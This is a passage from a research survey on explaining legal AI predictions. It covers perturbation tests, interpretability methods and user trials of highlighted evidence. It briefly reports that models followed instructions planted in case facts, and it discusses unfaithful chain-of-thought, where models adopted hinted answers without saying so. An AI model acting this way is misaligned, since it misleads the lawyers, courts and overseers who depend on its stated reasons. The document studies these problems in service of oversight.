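The French scores are the highest but still below what this crude rule would achieve. The models' F1 for opposing passages never exceeded 4. Part of the problem is that the scoring uses only the direction of the change. A model is scored as correct on a neutral passage only if removing it leaves the model's confidence unchanged, and almost 90% of the shortened German texts had only neutral passages removed. Santosh and colleagues recommend a measure that also accounts for the size of the change.

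More accurate models did not reliably match the experts better. Adding machine-translated cases to the training data of a model for all three languages raised its prediction score in German from 68.7 to 70.6 but lowered its F1 for supporting passages from 27 to 22.

For the substitution test, the researchers replaced the name of the lower court that had decided the case with the names of other lower courts. The name took up about seven of the 350 words in an average text. Confidence changed by an average of 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, the language and the direction of the change. Between 0.1% and 4.9% of the substitutions turned an approval into a dismissal, and the range was similar for the reverse. In *From Occlusion to Transparency*, an earlier thesis on the same task, Baumgartner (2022) also found that a different court could affect the prediction, but with no distinct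 pattern by canton, region or area of law.

The court's name should not decide a case when the facts are the same, so the flipped labels are evidence of a fault in the classifiers. They are less clear evidence of a special bias about courts. Establishing that would also require knowing how often replacing some other seven-word phrase flips the label. In most cases, the label stayed the same whichever court the researchers inserted, so a highlight that left out the court's name would not have hidden the reason for the label.

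### Swapping the legal authority

An experimenter can also hold the facts fixed and change the law. Sadhu and colleagues did this with seven open-weight generative models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, including one trained for legal reasoning that they had to reconstruct from partly published weights. Each model reasoned about a case, named the legal authority it relied on, and gave a verdict. The researchers then replaced the authority with an unrelated one, for example by asking whether the facts of an ECtHR case violated Article 3 instead of Article 8.

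The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. The table shows how often the verdict changed after the swap, with the range across models and pairs of authorities.

| Benchmark | Swap | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| ECtHR | One Convention article for another | 31% to 66% |
| US Supreme Court | One subject area for another | 30% to 77% |
| ContractNLI | One contractual obligation for another | 43% to 50% |
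| CaseHOLD | A precedent's name for "Doe v. Roe" | 0% to 22% |

The high naming rates mean little, because the prompt included an instruction to name an authority, and the models' first sentence usually repeated the one in the question. How often the answers changed is also hard to interpret on its own. If the state violated neither Article 8 nor Article 3, a model should answer "no violation" both times. In CaseHOLD, where the model chooses which of five legal holdings fits an excerpt from a US judgment, the excerpt may already contain everything the model needs, in which case the model could reasonably ignore the precedent's name.

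A cleaner test uses only cases in which the correct answers for the two articles differ, such as those with a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. A model that predicts the same outcome for both articles is then wrong about one of them. The table compares the original samples with these restricted ones.

| Model | ECtHR, all | ECtHR, answers differ | US Supreme Court, all | US Supreme Court, answers differ | ContractNLI, all | ContractNLI, answers differ |
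|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 48% | 43% | 33% | 43% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 52% | 30% | 37% | 48% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 53% | 54% | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 21% | 33% | 47% | 50% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37% | 43% | 60% | 67% | 43% | 67% |

The rates rose here for all five models on ContractNLI, but for only three on each court benchmark. They should have risen sharply if the low rates in the full samples had come only from cases with the same correct answer.

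Even in the restricted samples, ordinary mistakes keep the rate below 100%. A model that is right 80% of the time on each question, with independent errors, would change its verdict in 68% of cases, because it would be right about both questions in 64% and wrong about both in 4%. On ContractNLI, the models were 58% to 77% accurate in the full sample, so ordinary mistakes could account for most of the shortfall. They are less likely to explain Qwen3-8B's result on the ECtHR cases. It was 89% accurate about Article 8, and similar accuracy about Article 3 would have produced a change in about 80% of cases, rather than the observed 48%.

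Generative models can also change their answers for trivial reasons. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, the verdict changed in 14% to 23% of cases, compared with 31% to 59% when they swapped the article. The swap therefore had an effect beyond that of new wording. A second baseline, which replaced the real authority with a placeholder that had no legal standing, gave less support for this conclusion. On the ECtHR cases, the placeholder changed the verdicts of both Qwen models more often than the real swap did. Swapping the article also changes the legal question, a problem the researchers therefore treat as unresolved.

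Most comparisons used only 30 cases per model, so one case moved a rate by more than three percentage points, and the restricted ContractNLI sample had at most 12 cases. Qwen3-14B's rate of 31% on the ECtHR cases has a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 48%. These samples are too small to rank the models reliably, but the results show that a correctly named authority is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it. In a separate test, the models often followed instructions planted in the case facts.

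### Interactions among phrases

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, masked phrases in legal cases to find which ones affected a model's judgment together. Two senior lawyers chose ten informative phrases in each case, and the researchers tested all 1,024 combinations. They then fitted a set of AND and OR rules that reproduced the model's score for the label in every version. An AND rule adds its weight to the score if all its phrases are present, and an OR rule adds its weight if at least one is.

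In the letter case, the original invented classifier gives 0.35 without sentences 2 and 3. An OR rule that adds 0.46 if at least one of them is present, plus 0.05 for sentence 2 and 0.04 for sentence 3, reproduces all its outputs. The strict classifier's outputs require an AND rule that adds 0.54 if both sentences are present, plus 0.01 for sentence 2. The rules distinguish the two classifiers even though their Shapley values are the same.

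A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases are misleading ones, such as those that describe what someone other than the defendant did. An AND rule counted as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The researchers divided the weight of an OR rule equally among its phrases and counted the part belonging to relevant phrases as reliable. They then calculated

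reliable share = total size of reliable effects / total size of all effects.

In one criminal case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM-7B, a generative model trained on legal text, correctly predicted "assault" for Andy. The phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" raised the score for that prediction by 0.47 and 0.33, but "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93, even though Bob had used the shovel. Only 41.5% of the effects were reliable for SaulLM-7B, and 44.5% for BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model that correctly predicted "intentional injury".

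Chen and colleagues tested these two models and two general-purpose ones with 14 billion parameters on 100 cases from each of five English and Chinese datasets. They found that over half of the interactions were unreliable. Most of the effects came from rules with few phrases, and more than 60% cancelled each other out.

These figures depend on what counts as unreliable. In Andy's case, the word "death" lowered the score for "assault" by 1.04, and the researchers counted this as unreliable because Bob caused the death. But a death makes a more serious charge than assault more likely, so the model may have learned the right legal distinction and applied it to the wrong person. The definition can also overstate reliability, because an AND rule that combines a relevant phrase with an irrelevant one counts as entirely reliable.

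The exact match between the rules and the model's scores doesn't show that the network follows those rules, because enough AND rules can reproduce any set of 1,024 scores. The finding that a small number of rules gives a close match is more informative. The scores also concern only the label's tokens, so they are weak evidence about a model that writes a long argument before giving its label.

The researchers found more direct evidence of a fault when they changed the victim's occupation in another case, in which two men robbed Andy at knifepoint. SaulLM answered "robbery" when Andy was a judge but "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer, although a victim's occupation does not determine whether a robbery took place. More than 80% of the effects counted as reliable in both versions, so a high reliable share did not prevent this error.

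### Explanations that would reverse a denial

When a decision comes from written rules, an experimenter can calculate exactly which changes would reverse it. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, used this to test 20 generative models' explanations of denials by seven rule systems for computer access and US public benefits. The models ranged from open models with 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The study tests whether an explanation is useful for changing a decision. It does not test whether a model explains its own behaviour faithfully, because the rule systems made the decisions.

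In one example, a family applies for public housing with assets above $100,000 and a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars admission, much as either sentence 2 or sentence 3 is enough in the letter case. Gemma-4-12B's explanation, that the family's assets exceeded the limit, was true. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the home would still bar it from admission.

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. An explanation passes this test only if it cites at least one fact from every independent reason for the denial. In six of the seven rule systems, explanations that cited a single correct reason almost never passed when the denial had several.

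| Models | Recourse-valid explanations, denials with several reasons |
|---|---|
| Open, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| Open, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Frontier models | 92% to 99% |

Letting four of the open models reason first raised their rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. But six of nine runs with reasoning or frontier models fell below 80% when a denial had four or more independent reasons. An instruction to name every rule that caused the denial raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%.

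Checking whether the cited reasons were true did not reveal which explanations would fail. This check scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The second question is a better one for a developer to ask, but recourse validity is a generous standard because an explanation passes if *any* change to the cited facts would work. When three smaller models recommended specific changes, following the advice reversed the denial in only 17% to 21% of cases.

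### What "internal reasoning" can mean

"Internal reasoning" can mean the text a model writes before its answer, which a provider may hide from the user. It can also mean the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Reading the activations may show what information is present at some point in the computation, but showing that the model used it requires a further test.

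Hidden-state decoding translates the activations into a provisional answer. A common version, the logit lens, takes the hidden state *h* at an intermediate point and applies the network's own output step to it:

P = softmax(W · LN(h)),

where LN rescales the numbers and *W* converts them into a score for each possible next token. Sadhu and colleagues applied this at the end of every sentence of a model's reasoning. For the US Supreme Court cases and contracts, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They defined the commitment step as the earliest sentence after which the decoded verdict no longer changed.

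The ECtHR verdicts, "violation" and "no violation", each took several tokens, so the researchers sorted the 200 most probable tokens by keyword and corrected for how often each kind of word appeared. Without this correction, the commitment step moved in 8 of 30 cases for Qwen3-8B.

No model committed to a verdict in an ECtHR case before first naming the authority. That doesn't show that the authority shaped the verdict, because the models usually named it in their first sentence and the decoding began only at the end of that sentence. After committing, the models named the authority again in 20% to 70% of the ECtHR cases. This is weak evidence for or against the authority's influence, since a model can use an authority without naming it again, and a repeated name may play no part in the verdict.

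*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between tools that find correlations, such as the logit lens, and activation patching, which tests causes. (Concept erasure, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues used on an ECtHR classifier, also intervenes on internal states.) To patch the letter case, an experimenter would:

1. Run the model on the original text, with "without consent", and save its activations.
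2. Run it on an altered text with "with consent".
3. Run the altered text again, but replace the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of "violation" moves back towards its original value.

A large movement means the replaced activations carry information that affects the label. A small one is harder to interpret because another part of the network may carry the same information. According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), the results also depend on the texts chosen, the size of the patched unit and the measure of change, so they show that the activations contribute to the label in one setup but do not fully explain the model. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) provides a checklist for reporting such evidence.

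Circuit tracing is meant to map the path from the input to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains that the method replaces parts of the network with transcoders, which turn dense activations into a smaller number of active features. It then produces an attribution graph for one prompt, with weighted arrows from input tokens to features and from features to possible next tokens. In the letter case, a graph might link "opened" and "without consent" to a feature for interference with correspondence, and link that feature to "yes". The graph describes the replacement, which only approximates the original network. Someone also has to interpret the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of this work, but it groups features without considering where in the prompt they occur.

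### Long documents

Patching needs a separate run for every layer and position, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so testing every token of an average ECtHR training case would take roughly 100,000 runs. Patching whole paragraphs would take only about 1,400, but would show much less about how the model combined the facts. Attribution patching, a faster approximation, can identify promising layers and positions to test with full patching.

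Memory limits circuit tracing more than time does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) took only a minute or two to trace a prompt in a model with 14 billion parameters, but kept only the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced a model with 2 billion parameters, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. The letter case, at about 215 characters, is within that limit, but the average ECtHR case is more than 20 times the limit. Other work traces only selected tokens.

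A detailed trace of a whole judgment or contract therefore still appears impractical in late 2026. Research on legal models has begun, including *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) and *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026). According to the first, there has been very little interpretability research on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. For now, patching and tracing are better suited to specific questions about short extracts, such as whether the model distinguishes "with consent" from "without consent".

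### Written reasoning as evidence

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on a model's written reasoning instead of its hard-to-read activations is unsafe without further checks. They say an explanation is faithful only if each step affects the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, and the explanation discloses every important cause. They also list sound reasoning, but do not strictly require it.

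Barez and colleagues draw much of their evidence from other researchers' interventions. When one experiment put a suggested answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often adopted it, but their explanations mentioned its influence only about 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through features that resembled a lookup table, but its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues argue that such gaps are likely to persist, because a transformer processes many things in parallel while a written argument presents one sequence of steps.

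Supporters of written reasoning reply that it doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Mayne and colleagues, for example, found that explanations helped observers predict how current models would answer similar questions. On difficult tasks, a model may also need its written steps to reach the answer, so the steps are part of what causes it. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen, and recommend continuing to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring. They also note a criticism that tests with suggested answers can overstate unfaithfulness.

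The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. An explanation can improve predictions on average while omitting the fact that decided one case, and Mayne and colleagues themselves found some explanations that misled every observer. An average benefit is not enough for a lawyer contesting a particular decision. Written reasoning is more useful as a list of things to test. If it cites the lack of consent, the lawyer can change that fact and run the model again. The lawyer should also test facts the reasoning doesn't mention, such as the applicant's nationality, because it may omit a cause.

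### What a highlight of the input leaves out

A highlight can mark only text in the document, but the label also depends on what the model learned in training. For example, the six sentences in the letter case don't mention that the law protects letters between prisoners and lawyers. The model may also have memorised the outcome of a real case, as Raina and colleagues found with famous cases. If changing the names and dates changes the label, that may be a sign of memorisation. An unchanged label doesn't rule it out, because the other facts may be distinctive enough to identify the case.

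A highlight does not show which legal rule the model applied either. Suppose it marks sentences 2 and 6, on the opened letter and the missing justification. The model may treat every opening of a lawyer's letter without consent as a violation and merely become more confident when the government offers no justification. Or it may predict a violation only when the government does not justify opening the letter. To distinguish these rules, a lawyer could replace sentence 6 with a convincing justification, such as evidence that the letter contained a weapon. The model would still predict a violation under the first rule but not under the second.

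The highlight also omits the steps between the facts and the label. A model might first conclude that staff interfered with the prisoner's correspondence, then look for a justification, and then find a violation. Or it might associate words such as "prisoner", "letter" and "consent" with violations in its training data. Either process could produce the same highlight. An experimenter with access to the model's activations could patch them to look for the intermediate conclusion about interference. A lawyer using a closed commercial model could instead write new cases that use the same words but reverse who opened the letter or who gave consent, and check whether the label changes with the meaning.

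## Trials with people who use the highlights

Deletion tests, comparisons with lawyers' markings and altered cases examine the highlight or the model, but a court also needs to know whether its staff work better with highlights than without them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this property utility and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. To measure it, researchers give highlights to some people but not others and compare how quickly and accurately the two groups work.

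### Highlights meant to explain a prediction

In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (2021), Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues used attention weights to highlight the text behind predicted outcomes. The cases were disputes over internet domain names, in which a panel decides whether to transfer a name to the owner of a similar trademark. In a trial with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably make decisions faster or more accurate, though a trial of this size can miss a small effect.

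Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, studied ContractNLI's claims about non-disclosure agreements. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-3B, a generative model with 3 billion parameters, to predict the dataset's three labels. The model was right about 90% of the time. The participants had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal roles. Each condition had 35 to 40 of them, and each person reviewed up to six claims:

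1. The participant read an agreement and answered a simple question about it, which showed that they were paying attention.
2. The participant then saw a claim and, after a delay, could choose to see the model's prediction and its confidence.
3. The participant gave a first answer.
4. In the highlight condition, the participant could then see the most important 5%, 10% or 20% of words, scored with gradient × input, and answered again.

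Another condition replaced the highlights with the three training examples that had most influenced the prediction. The table compares the participants' final answers with the model's. The first column of figures shows how many F1 points the participants scored below the model.

| Condition | Points below the model | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
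| Prediction and confidence | 17.0 | 76% | 28% |
| Also a job role, a past record and a "don't know" option | 18.5 | 77% | 14% |
| Also feedback after each claim | 10.7 | 84% | 27% |
| Also highlights | 9.6 | 87% | 15% |
| Training examples instead of highlights | 10.0 | 86% | 15% |

The fairest comparison is between the condition with highlights and the condition with feedback but no highlights. Highlights brought participants only 1.1 points closer to the model, while feedback had brought them 7.8 points closer. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues concluded that neither highlights nor training examples improved decisions beyond the level reached with the prediction and its confidence. In every condition, participants would have scored higher by accepting all the model's predictions.

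### Highlights that guide a reader through a complaint

Two other trials used highlights from a model that summarises lawsuits rather than predicting their outcomes. Editors with legal training at Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, check the model's summaries of the allegations in new court cases. *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of highlight with two of these editors. Attention highlights shaded each word according to the attention the model had given it while writing the summary. Overlap highlights marked the sentences whose wording best matched the summary, whether or not they had influenced the model.

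Each editor checked summaries in two rounds, three weeks apart. In each round, they checked 11 summaries with each kind of highlight and 11 without any. The table gives the median seconds per summary.

| | Round 1, attention highlights | Round 1, no highlights | Round 2, overlap highlights | Round 2, no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First editor | 73 | 132 | 117 | 72 |
| Second editor | 84 | 171 | 130 | 128 |
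| Both | 83 | 148 | 118 | 120 |

The median time fell from 148 to 83 seconds with attention highlights and barely changed with overlap highlights. However, the first editor's median without highlights fell from 132 seconds in round 1 to 72 in round 2, about the same as with attention highlights. Easier cases or more practice may therefore affect the times as much as highlights do. Norkute and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the edited summaries, so the trial can't show whether the editors missed more errors when they worked faster.

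Norkute and colleagues suggest that attention highlights worked better partly because they represented the model's decisions more closely. The experiment can't establish this, because the two kinds of highlight also looked different. Attention highlights shaded many words in several tones, and the editors used the lighter ones to find details missing from the summary. Overlap highlights often marked a single passage, which the editors spent time checking.

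Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested the attention highlights on a much larger group, 206 students from nine US law schools. The students read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered multiple-choice questions about facts and allegations in them. They also rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained their rating. The researchers randomly assigned each student to receive no AI assistance, a one-sentence summary of each complaint, highlights, or both.

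Students with highlights alone took an average of 941 seconds, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by students without assistance. Summaries alone saved no time. Students with both were slower than those with highlights alone. Nielsen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that too much assistance can reduce the benefit, but the evidence is weak because the difference met only a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.1).

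All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than half a standard deviation, or about 7 percentage points, between the best and worst groups, but a smaller loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Highlights also had no measurable effect on how students rated the plaintiffs' cases, how much they wrote, or whether they scrolled to the end.

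These results apply to good model output. Nielsen and colleagues chose the three complaints from those whose summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish. Of 100 randomly selected complaints, 58 had summaries that met this standard. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model misunderstood a complaint and highlighted the wrong passages.

### How highlights affected reading

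A lawyer who reads only the highlighted text might miss something important. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem using data from the same 206-student experiment. Software had recorded which lines were on each student's screen every second. The paper compares students who had only a summary with students who also had highlights, and finds no detectable difference in the share of time that each part of a complaint was visible. In one of the three complaints, students with highlights also moved through the text more uniformly.

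The scrolling data is some evidence that the students didn't skip unmarked sections. But marked and unmarked lines appear on the screen together, so the data can't show which sentences a student read. The analysis also left out the students who had highlights but no summary, the group that saved the most time.

It's not clear why highlights saved time. They may have helped students find the right passage sooner, even though students with highlights did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted. Students had no time limit and could usually tell when they had found the right passage, so finding it sooner would have made them faster but not more accurate.

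### Quotes for checking court filings

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* describes the most detailed of these trials, which tested the Default Assistant on debt-collection cases. The researchers first audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys debts. In 37 cases, the plaintiff should have had to correct errors before judgment. Four cases contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and four had major defects, such as a lawsuit filed too late, that should have prevented judgment.

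In a separate random sample of 100 requests for default judgment, the researchers found six with major defects. The court had not rejected any of the 100 over the requirements the researchers checked.

The Default Assistant extracts and verifies quotes before it writes a recommendation. It divides each of seven legal requirements into smaller questions and searches the case file separately for each question. If any answer is "Not Satisfied", the whole requirement is too. The reader sees the recommendation and an explanation with numbered citations. Opening a citation shows the original page, usually with the quoted text highlighted in blue.

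The researchers developed the system on 20 cases and kept 180 for testing. Law students independently reviewed each case three times, and the majority answer became the reference label. The students took an average of 14 minutes per case, while court staff have four. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.56 for the last payment date to 0.82 for the debtor's address, so some reference labels are less certain than others.

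For the trial, 66 law students completed 80 minutes of training that the researchers had designed with a research attorney from the court. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without the Default Assistant. Both groups had the case files and a checklist. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each, which produced 217 reviews per group.

With the Default Assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose by 4.9 percentage points, a relative gain of 5.6%. Review time fell by 12.6 seconds per requirement, or 25.9%. Both differences were statistically significant. The students' confidence also rose slightly, but that difference was not significant.

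The next table gives the results for each requirement. The charge-off balance is the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and the chain of title lists the companies that have bought it since. The last two columns show how many defects the students caught.

| Requirement | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, aided | Accuracy, assistant alone | Defects caught, unaided | Defects caught, aided |
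|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 86% | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 94% | 94% | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 91% | 89% | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Chain of title | 87% | 92% | 92% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 99% | 98% | No defects | No defects |
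| Request consistent with complaint | 90% | 90% | 93% | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

Recall, the share of defects that reviewers caught, fell from 75% to 67% for the debtor's address and from 82% to 76% for the charge-off balance. These falls represent only two cases and one case respectively, so they could easily be due to chance. They still matter, because a court would use the tool mainly to catch defects. Even with the assistant, the students missed four of the nine defects in the chain of title.

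Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When students rejected a case over the last payment date, the unaided group was right 42% of the time and the aided group 59%. The effect on court staff could be different because the court had rejected very few cases. The researchers suggest that staff might improve more than the students did at catching defects.

No group saw the recommendations without the quotes, so the trial can't isolate what the quotes contributed. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. Copying every recommendation would have raised a student's accuracy by an average of about 4 percentage points across the seven requirements, which is most of the 4.9-point improvement. Aided students did slightly better than the assistant on four requirements, which suggests that they corrected some of its mistakes. They might have done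 so by reading the quotes, or by reading the files as the unaided group did.

The researchers also tested the assistant alone for bias by changing defendants' names to suggest different races and genders. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This test covers only names and doesn't show whether human reviewers would treat the defendants equally.

### Over-reliance

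Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers often measure over-reliance as

wrong predictions that people follow / all wrong predictions they see.

If a model mislabels 20 cases and lawyers agree with it in 15, they have accepted 75% of its errors. But some of those lawyers might have made the same mistake without the model. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe a better measure, in which people answer before and after seeing the prediction. Researchers can then count how often a wrong prediction makes someone abandon a correct answer.

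In the contract trial, when the model was wrong, participants with feedback but no highlights were correct in 27% of cases. With highlights, the figure was 15%. Highlights may have made wrong predictions more convincing, but each condition had roughly 220 answers and probably only 25 to 30 wrong predictions, so the gap could come from three or four answers.

Errors in the reference labels can also make people appear over-reliant on the model. In a follow-up, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues showed 43 participants only cases that the model had supposedly got wrong, and warned them that the predictions were probably mistaken. One of the researchers then rechecked 29 answers from participants who had commented on the highlights, and changed the reference label for 11. On these 29 answers, the participants' F1 rose from 35 to 79 and the model's rose from 0 to 27. Some of the predictions counted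 as wrong had therefore been right, and agreeing with those was not over-reliance.

Highlights can also make readers wrongly believe that the model has checked everything. One editor in the trial by Norkute and colleagues said that the shading made it seem as if the model had looked at the whole case. An editor also concluded that a complaint mentioned no injuries, reasoning that the model would have shaded them. But the software had attention scores for only the first 4,800 words or punctuation marks of each document, and gave everything after that a score of zero. An injury described after that point would not have been shaded.

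*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* cites earlier research in which explanations showing which parts of an input influenced a prediction increased over-reliance on incorrect recommendations. Its authors chose quotes for that reason. However, their results don't separate cases where the assistant was right from those where it was wrong, so they don't show how often students followed a mistaken recommendation.

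### Highlights compared with written explanations

Unlike a highlight, a written explanation can connect the facts to a conclusion. This may help readers spot a bad argument or persuade them to accept one.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested written explanations with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The participants were 80 science and engineering students in four groups of 20. Each answered ten questions and was paid for every correct answer. All saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers had chosen questions on which it was right six times out of ten.

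| Shown with the model's answer | Accuracy | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations scored above 60%, the score students would have got by accepting every answer. The explanations helped them accept right answers and correct wrong ones, but they still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected. The paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting mistakes. One is probably a copying error, which makes the evidence on corrections less certain.

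The LSAT experiment had no highlight condition, so it can't show that written explanations work better than highlights. Cohen and colleagues compared the two on visual puzzles, using heatmaps to highlight the parts of the image that most affected the model's answer. They gave 100 students ten puzzles each, again with a model that was right 60% of the time. Students without AI scored 24.6%, while the four groups that saw a model's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding heatmaps, written explanations or probabilities made no significant difference.

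The puzzle results don't transfer easily to legal texts. The heatmaps marked shapes instead of sentences, and came from a different model than the written explanations. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT better because readers can compare them directly with an argument in words, whereas in a puzzle they must translate the words back into shapes. Legal documents are also in words, but LSAT questions are short enough that a reader can check the argument without searching a 55-page file.

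People's impressions are a poor substitute for these measurements. In another puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered alone, then after seeing the model's answer, and finally after seeing a heatmap or written explanation. The heatmap or explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Similarly, in *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system that explained court judgments and linked its explanations to the original passages. The 16 readers, who had no legal training, worked faster than with an ordinary PDF and felt that they understood the decision better, but their comprehension scores did not reliably improve.

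### Why the results differ

The highlights in the trials served different purposes. The Default Assistant's quotes help a reader verify a recommendation. Once a reviewer has found the last payment date on the original page, it no longer matters how the model found it. In the contract trial, highlights were supposed to show enough of the model's reasoning for readers to judge whether its prediction was right. This is harder because a model can find the right passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the follow-up, where most predictions were wrong, participants often said the highlights had helped them find relevant text.

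The letter case has the same difficulty. Highlighting sentence 2 lets a lawyer confirm within seconds that staff opened the letter without consent, but it doesn't help the lawyer decide whether this violated Article 8. The lawyer could also mistake a relevant highlight for a sign that the prediction is correct.

A highlight is also more useful when finding a fact takes longer than assessing it. The Default Assistant trial is good evidence for this because the same students used the same system for different requirements. They saved 30% to 33% of their time on the last payment date, the charge-off balance, the debtor's address and the sworn declaration, which all required searching several pages. They saved 19% on the chain of title, which required more reasoning, and 7% on the agreement to the debt, which was usually easy to find.

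Participants in the contract trial saw the highlights only after they had read the agreement and given a first answer, so the highlights had little chance to help them search. Participants also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each claim. The trial was a reasonable test of whether highlights improve a decision, but it couldn't show the kind of time saving that Nielsen and colleagues found.

The model's accuracy also matters. If the model is usually more accurate than its users, anything that encourages them to follow it will raise their average accuracy, even if they accept more of its mistakes. The law students in the default-judgment trial could have benefited in this way. In the contract trial, participants chose to see the model's prediction for only slightly more than half of the claims, so they often went without its help. Users of a less accurate model have more to gain from catching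 its errors, but the LSAT results show that catching them can be difficult even with a useful explanation.

People could instead review only the cases that a model is likely to get wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimated that selecting these cases perfectly would cut the review time for their contract claims from 123 hours to 14. But the best language model they tested identified only 30% of the wrong predictions, and adding highlights to the input made two of the models slightly worse at finding errors.

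### What the trials leave out

The complaint-reading and default-judgment trials both used law students, and none of the trials tested sitting judges. Nielsen and colleagues cite experiments in which students and judges behaved differently when deciding cases, but argue that such differences may affect finding facts less than reaching a judgment. That is plausible, but a judge who has handled hundreds of similar cases may already know where to look, and so gain less from a highlight.

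The trials also provide little evidence about long-term use. The Default Assistant experiment lasted four hours, including training. After several months of mostly correct recommendations, court staff might stop opening the citations, or they might learn which recommendations need the most care. Nielsen and colleagues cite research in which the effect of criminal risk scores on judges faded over time. The Default Assistant's developers plan a year-long study at the court before deploying it permanently.

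None of the trials included highlights that researchers knew to be unfaithful, so they leave open whether faithfulness affects people's decisions. Researchers could test this using a classifier whose behaviour they had already tested by ablation. They would give each lawyer one of four versions of each case: the prediction alone, or the prediction with a faithful highlight, a random highlight of the same length, or a convincing highlight of text that had not influenced the prediction. If lawyers caught the classifier's mistakes equally often with faithful and unfaithful highlights, better faithfulness scores would be of little use for that task. If they caught fewer mistakes with the convincing but unfaithful highlights, a court would have a strong reason to test faithfulness before showing highlights to its staff.

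## What the law requires of an explanation

Even if highlights helped lawyers catch every mistake, they would not give a losing party the explanation it can expect from a court. A court has to give reasons that justify its decision by connecting the facts to a legal rule. A highlight is meant to identify passages that caused the model's output, in the sense that changing them would have changed the output. The legal rule may not appear anywhere in the text the model read.

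### A perfect highlight of the letter case

Suppose a tool marks sentences 2, 3 and 6 of the letter case, reports that sentences 2 and 3 are interchangeable, and gives the exact effect of every deletion on the prediction. A court would still have to do most of the legal reasoning needed to find a violation of Article 8.

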